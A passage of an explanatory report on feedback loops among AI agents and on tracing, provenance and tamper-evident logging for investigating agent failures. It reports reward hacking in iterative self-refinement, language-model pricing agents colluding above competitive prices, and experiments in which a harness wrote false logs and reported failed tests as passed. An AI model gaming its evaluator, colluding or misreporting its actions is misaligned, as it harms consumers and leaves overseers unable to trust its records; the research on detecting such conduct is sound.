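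Retraining may not settle on the most accurate model possible. In another of their examples, the bias of a coin shifts towards the prediction. The coin would land heads 70 percent of the time if nobody made a prediction, and its chance of heads rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point the forecast is above 50 percent. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 percent, which is correct for the coin it produces. A forecast of 83 percent would have a lower average squared error, because it makes the coin land heads more often and so makes it more predictable. An accuracy score taken after deployment therefore can't show whether a model predicts the world well or has made the world easier to predict.

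*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to language models retrained on generated text. Researchers worry about "model collapse", in which the loop settles by losing information, as some kinds of text disappear from the model's output over repeated rounds of training.

### Experiments with language models in a loop

Feedback loops can form between language models without any retraining. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) connected two models, a generator that wrote a text and an evaluator that scored it and suggested changes, and repeated the cycle. It compared the evaluator's scores with those of human annotators, and the two sets of scores diverged. The generator was improving its text by the evaluator's standard but not necessarily by a reader's, and a log of the evaluator's rising scores would not reveal the difference.

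*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a modern version of the Amazon case, in which competing language-model agents quickly raised prices above the competitive level on their own. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt substantially changed how high the prices went. The agents' concern about starting a price war also contributed to the higher prices.

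When AI agents set prices, how high the prices go depends heavily on the other sellers, so testing one agent alone would not predict them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices repeatedly without knowing the demand function. Two "patient" agents, prompted to maximise long-term profit, ended up charging 22 percent above the competitive price, while two short-sighted agents stayed close to it. A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one reached 10 percent above, and a pair with unequal access to market data reached 7 percent. With three patient agents, prices rose to 36 percent above the competitive level, but they were only 11 percent above it with four and 3 percent with five.

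Feedback between agents also depends on what each agent can see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deploying pricing agents. Agents that saw the raw price history, including their rival's prices, and set a price every period could keep prices high when they played against each other. Agents that received a summary of their own profits, and only occasionally updated the probabilities with which they chose each price, moved towards the competitive price level.

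Mixed markets could produce price cycles. One agent set a high price as an anchor, and the other learned to stay just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win back sales, or reset it to the maximum. An investigator might see collusion in one week of such a market and a price war in another. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing these agents requires more than examining the prompt and the model.

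Agents can also settle on shared habits. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues based on the naming game. In each round, two agents from a population each choose a word, gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. No agent sees the whole population, but the population reliably converges on one word. Each match makes both agents more likely to use the word again with other partners, who may later use it with them. A word with an early lead therefore tends to spread until all the agents use it.

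Population size can determine which word a group agrees on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2025) used the same payoffs with eleven pairs of competing words and four models. To study large groups, it replaced the running models with simulated agents that chose words with probabilities measured from each model. Above a certain group size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Tests on a small group may therefore be misleading about how a large one will behave.

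### Joining the traces

A trace, the linked record of the operations for one task, usually ends when the task does. Each of profnath's daily price changes was a separate task. If both sellers had kept traces, ten rounds of the loop would have appeared as about twenty short traces split between two companies' logs. The traces would have had no identifier in common, and none would have contained an error.

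An investigator can join such traces through the shared state, here the public prices. Profnath's program reads $2,198,177.95 and writes $2,194,441.05. A few hours later, bordeebook's program reads $2,194,441.05 and writes a price that profnath's program reads the next day. Matching each write to the later reads of the same version links the separate tasks into one chain. Prices this unusual are easy to match even without version numbers, but a price of $60.00 could have come from several unrelated writes.

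The joined records form a provenance graph, which shows which inputs each system used to make each output. A correct provenance graph contains no loops, because an output can depend only on earlier ones. Tuesday's price, for example, depends on Monday's and can't depend on Wednesday's. The loop appears only when the investigator treats all the versions of one price as a single item, so software that searches individual traces for loops will miss it.

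If the logs record how each system responded to its input, multiplying those responses along the path gives an estimate of the gain, as it did for the two booksellers. The ratio of one day's price to the previous day's can be misleading when other influences also affect the price. A daily rise of 27 percent could come from a loop or from some outside pressure.

### Loop or common cause?

Two shops whose lamp prices rise together may be copying each other, or they may share a cause, as the two firms with the same faulty price feed did. Even if one shop always raises its price first, that doesn't show which explanation is right, because that shop may react faster to a supplier's costs. Both can be true at once, with an outside event starting a rise that the loop then multiplies.

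Random noise can separate the two. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, give the example of a search engine whose classifier identifies news. The engine promotes pages that the classifier rates as news, more people click on them, and the clicks raise the rating further. But today's and tomorrow's ratings would be similar without any loop. Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random amount ν to each published prediction and check whether the next prediction moves with it. In the simplest, linear case, they estimate the gain as

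Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν),

where Cov measures how far two quantities vary together and Var how much one varies. A random number generator produced ν, so no outside event can explain why the next prediction follows it.

Profnath could have done this by adding $1 to the prices of some books, chosen at random, and subtracting $1 from the others. Suppose this $2 difference made the first group's average price the next day $2.54 higher, relative to the second group's, than it would otherwise have been. The gain would then be 2.54/2 = 1.27. The estimate's standard error is the natural variation in prices divided by the size of the random change and by the square root of the number of prices. If the natural variation is ten times the random change, 10,000 prices give a standard error of 0.1, which easily separates 1.27 from zero but hardly from 1.1.

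Wager and colleagues tested the method by planting artificial feedback in historical logs from a search-engine classifier, and recovered its approximate shape. The method needs no list of the routes by which influence might return, so it can detect a loop that nobody suspected. It doesn't identify the other systems involved, but joined traces can. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that adding more noise improves the measurement but worsens predictions for users. The comparison has to cover enough time, since a test that covers only the next day will miss a loop that takes a week.

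A firm can also test for a loop by holding its own output fixed, which needs no cooperation from anyone else. Suppose profnath had frozen its price for a week. If the loop was driving bordeebook's price, that price should have risen at most once more and then stopped. If the cause lay elsewhere, it should have kept rising. The price drop on 19 April accidentally tested half the loop, bordeebook's response to profnath. Bordeebook's price fell from more than $23 million to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times profnath's new price, and no change in demand for fly textbooks could explain that.

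Freezing the output, and not only the rule, is important because both Amazon programs had fixed rules throughout. Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a simple trial-and-error learning program. Prices were 8 percent above the competitive level while the learning program kept learning, and 2 percent above when it was frozen. This suggests that some of the increase needed both sides to adapt. The result can't show how much of the 22 percent increase reached by two language models needed both to adapt, because the rival in this test was a different kind of program.

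Outside the laboratory, investigators may have to rely on comparisons between markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competitors. Margins rose after both competitors adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A rise in oil prices would not easily explain this difference, because it would affect both kinds of market. But the firms chose whether to adopt the software, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment's.

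With language models, the common cause can also be their training. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models in Ashery's experiment may have learned about such games from their training data, so they could appear to invent a convention while repeating what they had read. Flint's results make this objection harder to dismiss, because large populations of the same model kept arriving at the same word.

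Changing some agents' behaviour is a better test of whether agents influence each other than watching them agree. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), 24 agents had already settled on a word when six of them began to insist on another. After 162 interactions, the whole population had switched. Shared training might explain why the agents initially agreed, but it doesn't easily explain why the other 18 switched. This was a single run of one model, chosen because it converges, so it doesn't establish how often a minority would succeed.

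## How do tracing standards follow a task, and where do they lose it?

An investigator could match the two booksellers' prices by hand because the prices were so unusual. Tracing standards automate this matching by passing identifiers from system to system along with the work. They build on a 1978 paper about what the order of events can and can't establish.

### Possible causes

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before" that doesn't depend on clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b* if

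- both occurred in the same process (a program carrying out its steps in order) and *a* came first,
- *a* was the sending of a message and *b* was its receipt, or
- a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, even if they occurred an hour apart by wall clock. In the lamp case, if we treat writing and reading a file as sending and receiving a message, the stock agent's write at 09:00 happened before the wrong price at 09:20. If the retailer's advertising agent drafted a newsletter at 08:50 and no other system read it until noon, the draft and the price were concurrent.

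Lamport says the relation means that *a* could have affected *b*. Everything the stock agent did before saving the file, including counting the office chairs, happened before the wrong price, but most of it didn't affect the price. So the relation mainly helps rule out causes. Since no path leads from the newsletter to the price, the newsletter didn't cause it. To learn which of the remaining candidates mattered, the retailer still has to rerun its agent with a correct file.

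Lamport also described a counter that puts events in a consistent order. Each process raises its counter between events, each message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. If the stock agent saves the file at count 7 and the pricing agent's counter is at 3, reading the file moves the pricing agent's counter to 8. An event that happened before another always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove this order, because the counters of two processes that never communicate can also differ.

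This way of ruling out causes works only if the records include every message. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The second request can get the earlier timestamp because the phone call took place outside the system. Likewise, if the pricing agent opened the supplier's file but the read was not logged, the write and the price would look concurrent, and an investigator might wrongly clear the supplier.

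Lamport offers two remedies. The caller can pass the first request's timestamp along by phone, so that the friend's computer can assign a later one. Or everyone can use real clocks that agree closely enough, which requires

ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ,

where ε is the largest difference between any two clocks, κ is the largest error in the rate at which a clock runs, and μ is the shortest time in which one system can affect another. For typical crystal clocks Lamport put κ at no more than one in a million, so in practice the clocks must agree to within the shortest travel time. If a request takes at least 5 milliseconds to arrive, clocks that differ by 20 milliseconds can show it arriving before it left. Two clocks with that rate error can drift 0.17 seconds apart in a day. Tracing systems therefore rely mainly on passing information along with the request.

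### Dapper

Google built a tracing system called Dapper because a single web search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw a slow result often couldn't tell which service had caused it. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) explains that every operation produces a span, which contains its own identifier, the identifier of the parent span that started it, and a trace identifier shared by all the spans for one search. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the whole tree of spans, whose root is the span with no parent.

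Nearly all Google programs called one another through a shared code library, and Dapper used that library to pass the identifiers along. Programmers had to pass them on by hand in only 73 of thousands of applications. Three firms that trade desk lamps, by contrast, have no such library in common.

The tree also helps when clocks are unreliable. A program must send a request before another machine can receive it, and that machine must send its reply before the program can receive it. Dapper's analysis tools use this order to set limits on when the other machine did the work, whatever its clock showed. Tracing tools can instead infer the connections from the timing of messages, without identifiers, but that takes more data and is less precise.

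Tracing every request in one of Google's web-search clusters raised the average response time by 16.3 percent, while tracing 1 in 1,024 had no measurable effect. Dapper, Google's tracing system, therefore traced only a sample of requests. When it collected the records, it thinned them again by converting each trace identifier to a number between 0 and 1 and keeping the trace if the number fell below a threshold. Because all the spans in a trace share that identifier, Dapper kept or discarded each trace as a whole.

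Sigelman and colleagues argue that sampling loses little, because any important pattern in a busy service will occur thousands of times. That is reasonable for finding slow servers, but an investigator of the lamp case needs the record of one particular Tuesday, which sampling may have discarded.

Dapper also had trouble tracing requests that affected each other. When a program combined several requests into one operation, only one of them appeared responsible for it. A request could also be slow because others were ahead of it in a queue, but its own trace would not show this. The language-model server whose answers depended on other users' requests had a similar problem.

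### The traceparent header

For tracing to work between companies, they need a common format. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the consortium that sets standards for the web, defines one for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web services use. A program adds a line called traceparent to the headers of each request:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
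|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The version of the format |
| Trace-id | 4bf92f35…0e0e4736 | The whole trace. It stays the same from system to system. |
| Parent-id | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | The caller's current span. It changes with each new span. |
| Trace-flags | 01 | The caller may have recorded this request. With 00, it did not. |

A companion header, tracestate, has room for up to 32 entries in which different tracing products can keep information of their own.

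Suppose the pricing agent sends the header above when it downloads the stock file from the supplier's web server. The server starts a span of its own, with the identifier b9c7c989f97918e1, and records 00f067aa0ba902b7 as the parent. If it then has to fetch the file from a separate storage service, it sends that service

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b9c7c989f97918e1-01`

Only the parent-id is different. If a request arrives without a traceparent, the receiving system starts a new trace with a new trace-id.

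If all three firms in the lamp case had used the standard, their records would form three trees:

```
Supplier's trace, 09:00
Stock agent: morning summary
├─ Model call: write the summary
└─ Tool: save the file (lamp cost $4.00)

Retailer's trace, 09:20
Pricing agent: update the lamp price
├─ Model call: ask for the stock file
├─ Tool: download the stock file
│  └─ Supplier's web server: send the file
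│     └─ Supplier's storage service: fetch the file
├─ Model call: choose a price
└─ Tool: publish $6.00

Third firm's trace, 09:45
Purchasing agent: look for bargains
├─ Tool: open the retailer's shop page
│  └─ Retailer's web server: send the page
├─ Model call: decide what to buy
└─ Tool: order 500 lamps
   └─ Retailer's order service: accept the order
```

The retailer's trace includes two of the supplier's services but not the stock agent that made the mistake. The stock agent's trace had ended twenty minutes earlier. Each firm also stores its own spans, so nobody has the complete second or third tree until two firms combine their records.

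A parent link shows which operation started another, but not which data the started operation used. In the retailer's tree, downloading the file and choosing the price are separate branches, and the tree would look the same if the model had ignored the file. The skipped price check doesn't appear because spans record only operations that took place.

### What OpenTelemetry records about agents

W3C's standard covers the identifiers but not what a span should contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose software many companies use to produce traces, publishes naming rules for span contents, called semantic conventions. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names a model call's span after the operation and the model, such as "chat gpt-4". Other spans cover creating an agent, invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving documents.

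The table lists the main contents of a span for invoking an agent, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as of April 2026.

| Information | When software should record it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation, name of the model's provider | Always | Development |
| Agent's name, identifier and version | When available | Development |
| Conversation and data source identifiers | When available or applicable | Development |
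| Model requested | When available | Development |
| Model that answered, temperature, token counts | Recommended | Development |
| Full input messages | Only if the user opts in | Development |
| Type of error | When the operation fails | Stable |
| Server address | Recommended for calls to another process | Stable |

"Development" means the names and rules may still change. No entries specific to AI are stable, only general ones that also apply to ordinary web services.

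The names have changed. Version 1.37 replaced the label for the model's provider, version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents, and version 1.41 added one for whole workflows (Greptime, 2026). In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

The OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions were still unstable in October, when Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warned that if a software update renames a label, a search for the old name can miss part of the data without giving an error. An investigator could conclude that an agent made no calls when its calls were recorded under the new name. Fngi also considers the conventions fairly mature for single model calls but less so for agents that work together.

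Even a correctly labelled span can record the wrong provider. According to OpenTelemetry, the provider's name is the software's best guess. Several providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program may record "openai" when another company's model answered. The server address and the responding model's name can help correct this.

Some model providers now contribute their own spans. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) describes a beta feature for this that Anthropic launched on 14 October 2026. The customer's code can produce spans for its requests and the tools it runs, and Anthropic's servers can produce spans for the requests they receive and the tools they run, such as web search. If the customer turns on both, a request's spans appear in one trace. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry get only the spans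 from their own code.

### Trace context in agent protocols

Agents' messages don't always have HTTP headers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, can run over HTTP, but it can also connect an agent to a tool on the same computer through the tool's standard input and output streams, which have no headers. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP, which Greptime dates to version 1.39, therefore put the traceparent inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. The agent's software and the tool's server both have to support this. A server that ignores the field can still answer the call, but its spans will be missing from the trace.

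*Privacy and trace context*, part of the documentation for the agent product OpenClaw, describes a similar solution for WebSockets, connections that stay open for many messages. Each request can contain its own traceparent. The spans for the model calls and tools that follow join the caller's trace, including any spans that the software records after the main run has finished.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents, usually runs over HTTP, so trace context can travel in the ordinary headers. A2A's documentation recommends this, but a message without trace context is still valid. The protocol also gives each task an identifier. If an agent accepts a task on Monday and sends the result in a separate request on Wednesday, the two requests may belong to different traces, but the task identifier still connects them.

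### Where the trail breaks

OpenTelemetry repairs gaps mainly with span links, which point from one span to another that isn't its parent and may belong to a different trace. A span has at most one parent but can have many links, so links also suit operations that serve several requests at once, which Dapper attributed to just one of them.

A trace often breaks when a request crosses from one company's systems to another's. W3C requires a system that receives a traceparent to send one on, but allows it to restart the trace with a new identifier. A company may want to do this to prevent an outside service from using the trace-id to link several requests. *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, warns that outsiders could use the headers to infer a map of a network. Attackers could also run up a company's tracing bill by flooding it with requests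 marked for recording.

Span links can largely repair this break. When the purchasing agent opens the shop page, the retailer's web server can start its own trace and link its span to the one named in the incoming header. The link is useful only if the purchasing agent sent a header and the third firm agrees to look up the span. It also doesn't prove who made the request, because the header has no signature and W3C warns that attackers can forge trace-ids. The two firms should therefore check that their other records of the request match.

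Shared state breaks the trail even inside one company. A traceparent travels with a request, but the stock agent left its file in a folder and the pricing agent downloaded it twenty minutes later. The download span's parent is the pricing agent's task, and nothing connects it to the stock agent's write. Span links can repair this too, if the stock agent's software stores its trace-id and span-id with the file and the pricing agent's software reads them. This is Lamport's remedy of passing the timestamp along by phone. Queues that hold messages for later often have room for such identifiers, but ordinary files, caches and web pages usually don't carry them. OpenTelemetry's data source identifier is a weak substitute because it can show which collection an agent searched but not which version of a file it read.

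Shared credentials can hide which agent downloaded a file. If the retailer's pricing, advertising and forecasting agents all use the same password for the supplier's folder, the supplier's log shows only that the retailer downloaded the file. The traceparent doesn't identify the agent either, since its identifiers are random numbers. If the pricing agent recorded a span for the download, the retailer can match that span to the parent-id in the supplier's log. But an agent that reached the folder through code without tracing would leave no span to match.

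Span links can't show which agent used a shared password. OpenTelemetry's baggage feature can send an agent's name along with a request, but the caller chooses the name, so an agent or an intruder could supply a false one. The reliable fix is to give each agent its own credential, which is access control rather than tracing. The July 2026 Hugging Face case also involved a shared credential.

Sampling can discard the record of the one run that matters. If the pricing agent updates the lamp's price once a day and keeps 1 trace in 1,024, it will keep one about every 2.8 years. If the supplier independently samples at the same rate, both firms will keep their parts of the same trace about once in a million traces. The sampled flag makes this more likely by signaling to the next system that the caller is recording, but W3C treats the flag as a recommendation. Firms can also use the trace-id to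 decide which traces to keep, as Dapper did, so that they keep the same ones. This works best with random identifiers, and a later version of the W3C standard adds a flag that marks them as random.

A span link can't recover a discarded trace. Some tracing systems decide whether to keep a trace after the request has finished, for example keeping it if the request failed. Keeping traces of failed requests would not have helped with the lamp, because publishing a price of $6.00 caused no error. Some failures in the experiment with faulty messages between agents also gave no immediate signal.

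For most agents, the better solution is to record every run. Dapper took about 204 nanoseconds to start a trace, a negligible delay for an agent whose model calls take seconds. Sigelman and colleagues found that services with only dozens of requests per second could trace every request with acceptable overhead, and a pricing agent makes far fewer requests than that.

A complete trace may still leave out the text the model read. Dapper recorded the names of calls but not their contents, because the contents could include information that its engineers weren't allowed to see. OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts optional for similar reasons, and Anthropic's export leaves them out by default. The retailer could then see that its agent downloaded a file and called the model, but not that the file gave the lamp's cost as $4.00. An unusually low token count could mean that the software cut the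 file short, but token counts wouldn't reveal a misplaced decimal.

The existing option to record full content fixes this break, but only if someone turns it on before the failure. Digital Matters advises web agencies to leave it off until their clients agree in writing, because the prompts and answers go to whichever company runs the tracing service. Fngi describes a growing consensus that the content should go in separate event records instead of span labels. A firm could then let most engineers see the traces while restricting who can read the prompts.

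Trace records also expire. Google's systems produced more than a terabyte of sampled trace data a day in 2010, and Dapper's users wanted to keep it for at least two weeks. If traces are kept for only two weeks, the record of an agent saving a file to its memory in March will be gone by June. A span link to that record would still contain the right identifiers, but they would point to deleted data.

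Model providers set their own limits on how long they keep customers' prompts and answers, unless a law or contract requires otherwise. No tracing standard can extend those limits, so a customer has to save its own copy before the provider deletes the data. Anthropic's export makes this easier by sending spans to storage the customer chooses. It can't supply spans for requests made before the customer turned it on, and by default it leaves out the prompts.

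## What should logs contain so that influence can be traced?

Before anything goes wrong, the retailer has to decide what its agents will record, because it can't recover unsaved information later. It can start from the questions that someone investigating the $6.00 lamp would ask.

| Question | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model see? | The exact text of its input, with the version and hash of each source | The log gives a file name, but the file has changed since |
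| What did it produce? | Its full output, the action it proposed and the action that ran | Nobody can tell whether the model or other software set the price |
| Which model and settings? | Versions of the model, instructions and tools, and the temperature | Nobody can rebuild the agent to test it |
| Who authorised the action? | Who assigned the task, and exactly what they approved | A shared login hides who allowed the price change |
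| Who read the result? | Every later read, with the reader and the version | Nobody knows where else the error went |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, so two firms can check that they hold the same version of a file by comparing their hashes. But the hash can't replace the file. If the supplier overwrites its stock file and nobody has a copy, the hash can show that the pricing agent read a different version from the current one, but not that the earlier version gave the lamp's cost as $4.00.

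*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record of each agent action that covers the first four questions. The record also has one field for the action's effects, such as the reply from the shop's server, and another for the rules that software checked beforehand, with the results. The second field would help with the skipped price check. If the log has no entry for the check, the agent may have skipped it or the software may have failed to log it. An explicit entry, such as "comparison with last week's price: not run", shows that the check was skipped.

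A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove this for rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Their example is a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits both the query and the data returned.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between providers and versions, may contain private information or trade secrets, and may be something a provider's contract forbids logging. Without it, the retailer would lose a clue about why its agent skipped the check, although a model's explanation of its own action doesn't prove what caused the action.

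Records of approval need particular care because an agent's software often records the approvals for its own actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a person to approve each emailed attachment through a separate authorisation server. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy despite the confirmation in the chat window. Even a record of proper approval can't show what the person understood when giving it.

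### Logging reads

Logs should record reads as well as writes, because a log of writes can't show who used a file. When the supplier discovers the misplaced decimal, it needs a list of everyone who read the faulty version. Each entry should identify the reader and the version, and the log should include reads of copies from a cache or an agent's memory. The reader's own log should also record which part of the file entered the model's input, since software may have truncated the file.

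Heise's *AI assistant* explains that when Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a company document, the company's audit log should show that Copilot read it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* reports that a flaw let users get summaries without leaving an entry. The security researcher Zack Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on 17 August 2025 but reportedly chose not to notify customers. A company that checked its log before the fix to see who had used a confidential file could have missed some readers.

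### Provenance graphs

If systems log both reads and writes, an investigator can join the entries into a provenance graph. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a common vocabulary for such graphs. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. Tuesday's stock file and Wednesday's are two entities.
- An activity is something that happens over time, such as one run of the pricing agent.
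- An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity. In PROV this includes people and companies as well as software.

Named relations connect them. For the lamp, four of them would be:

```
shop price v88    wasGeneratedBy      pricing run
pricing run       used                stock file v212
pricing run       wasAssociatedWith   pricing agent
pricing agent     actedOnBehalfOf     retailer
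```

W3C published PROV long before companies used language-model agents, so PROV has no terms for prompts or models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. Each model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its name, provider and temperature, and generates a response. Each tool call is another activity, linked to the model calls that informed it. A programmer marks each tool with one line of code and wraps the model in a recording layer, and the software captures the rest.

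They designed it around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of different settings for the next one, and a program scores them. An agent that uses GPT-4o then picks a setting. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so one error could affect thousands of layers. The graph records this feedback loop as a chain of decisions, one for each layer.

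Souza and colleagues show how to use the graph to answer five kinds of question, such as which prompt and response led to a surprising decision, or where faulty data came from and where it spread. They used a workflow that imitates the printer's because the live link between the sensors and the simulation wasn't finished. They gave no figures for how much time or storage the recording takes.

### A record for the lamp

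The retailer's record of the wrong price could look like this:

```
Time           Tuesday 09:20:16
System         pricing agent 3.2, run by the retailer
Authority      pricing manager, standing approval for lamp prices
Model          name and exact version, temperature 0.7
Read           stock file v212          (hash 7c1e...)
               pricing instructions v9  (hash 03ab...)
Model input    full text saved          (hash e5d0...)
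Model output   "Publish desk lamp at $6.00"
Rule check     compare with last week's price: NOT RUN
Action run     publish price: desk lamp, $6.00
Effect         shop server accepted the price
Wrote          shop price v88
```

Suppose the three firms combine their records. The reads and writes are:

| Time | System | Read | Wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Supplier's stock agent | Manufacturer's price list v31, warehouse count v75 | Stock file v212 |
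| 09:20 | Retailer's pricing agent | Stock file v212, pricing instructions v9 | Shop price v88 |
| 09:30 | Retailer's advertising agent | Stock file v212 | Cost summary v1 |
| 09:45 | Third firm's purchasing agent | Shop price v88 | Order for 500 lamps |

To trace the source of shop price v88, the investigator finds the log row that records it and sees that the system that wrote the price had read the stock file and the pricing instructions. The stock file came from the manufacturer's price list and the warehouse count. If the saved copy of the price list gives the lamp's cost as $40.00, the decimal moved inside the supplier's system, but if it gives $4.00, the error was already in the price list.

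The investigator now searches in the other direction, for every row that read stock file v212, and finds reads by the pricing agent and the advertising agent. The pricing agent wrote the shop price, which the purchasing agent used for its order. So when the supplier corrects its file, somebody also has to deal with the price, the advertising agent's summary and the order. If the advertising agent's read had not been logged, this search would have missed the summary.

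### More suspects than causes

A provenance graph rules out more possible influences than Lamport's "happened before" relation does. The stock agent may have counted the office chairs before it wrote the file, but the graph connects the chairs to the lamp's price only if some recorded item passed the count on.

A record of what was used and produced still leaves too many possible causes. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. A chain of use and production is therefore necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and under PROV others have to decide whether there was any influence.

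This is a bigger problem with language models, because anything in a model's input may affect its output, even a remark next to a different product in the 3,000-product stock file. If every agent reads 20 items, each written by a different agent that had also read 20 items, a single price has 400 possible sources two steps back and 8,000 three steps back. The retailer can shorten the list by giving its agent only the lamp's row. Only a rerun can show which of the remaining items affected the price.

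Some tools build a graph afterwards from ordinary logs. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues) uses a language model to identify the agents, tasks, tools, inputs and outputs in a log, and how they connect. Every item in the graph links to the log lines that support it, so a person can check whether the model invented it. This is useful for companies that didn't record provenance at the time. But the connections are the model's interpretation of the log, and if a read wasn't logged, there is no line to link it to.

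### Hash chains

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log since the failure. In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

Here *H* is the function that computes the hash, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose record 2 contains the skipped price check, and somebody later changes "not run" to "passed". Record 2 now gives a different *h*₂, which is inconsistent with the *h*₃ stored with record 3. Deleting or reordering records breaks the chain in the same way.

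Because *H* is a public function, someone with full control of the log could make the change and recompute every later hash, and the new chain would look valid. The *aiAuthZ* (2026) system, which keeps its log away from the agent's machine, therefore lets its operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can alter. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the copy.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections on a log of 10,000 events, tampering with it at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed tampering with the last event because no later record contained that event's hash. Adding a combined hash for each batch of 100 events closed that gap. But neither method could detect a second, internally consistent version of the log that conflicted with the first. Detecting that required a copy of the batch hashes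 outside the operator's control, so they put one on a public blockchain. Two firms that trust the same timestamping service could use it instead of a blockchain.

### A valid log can still be false

A hash chain can show that a record hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but not that the record was true. If the pricing agent's software writes "price check passed" when no check took place, the chain will only show that this false record hasn't changed.

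In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and writes the log. They made the harness produce 28 false logs. Half omitted a reply from the model, and half contained a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's own hash chain was valid for all 28, but a log kept outside the harness exposed every one.

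Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected replies that contained several tool calls and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in those logs indicated that calls were missing.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Dai and colleagues gave models and human readers clean logs and logs with one careful alteration each. The model that best told them apart flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three people, flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the clean ones.

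Zhao and colleagues prove a related limit. If an agent could take a forbidden action without changing any record outside its own control, no reliable method can confirm from the records that it never did, because they would look the same either way. A violation is easier to prove, since one well-documented case is enough. In their email example, the agent's signed and chained log contains three emails with attachments, while the company's mail server shows four. Comparing the two doesn't show why they differ. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its usual software, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account.

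The second log should therefore come from something the agent has to pass through but can't control. Dai and colleagues placed recorders at two such points. One sat between the harness and the model and copied every message. The other recorded the programs the harness started and the files that changed. They then compared the harness's own account with the recorders' to find what the harness had left out and what it had added.

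Comparing the two logs from each of 84 runs, using rules fixed in advance, found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. The harness had no permission to write to the second log and could reach the internet only through the system that recorded it. The operator could still have altered that log, so the researchers also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched. The runs were all coding tasks of at most seven minutes. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a log that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

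Two recorders are better than one because a harness can send false results to the model as well as to the log. In 11 runs, altered software reported to both that a failed test had passed. The record of messages contained the same false result, but the other recorder had the test program's own failure signal. For the retailer, the shop's web server could be the second source. Its records can confirm that the agent published a price of $6.00, but not whether it checked the price first.

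### When only the text survives

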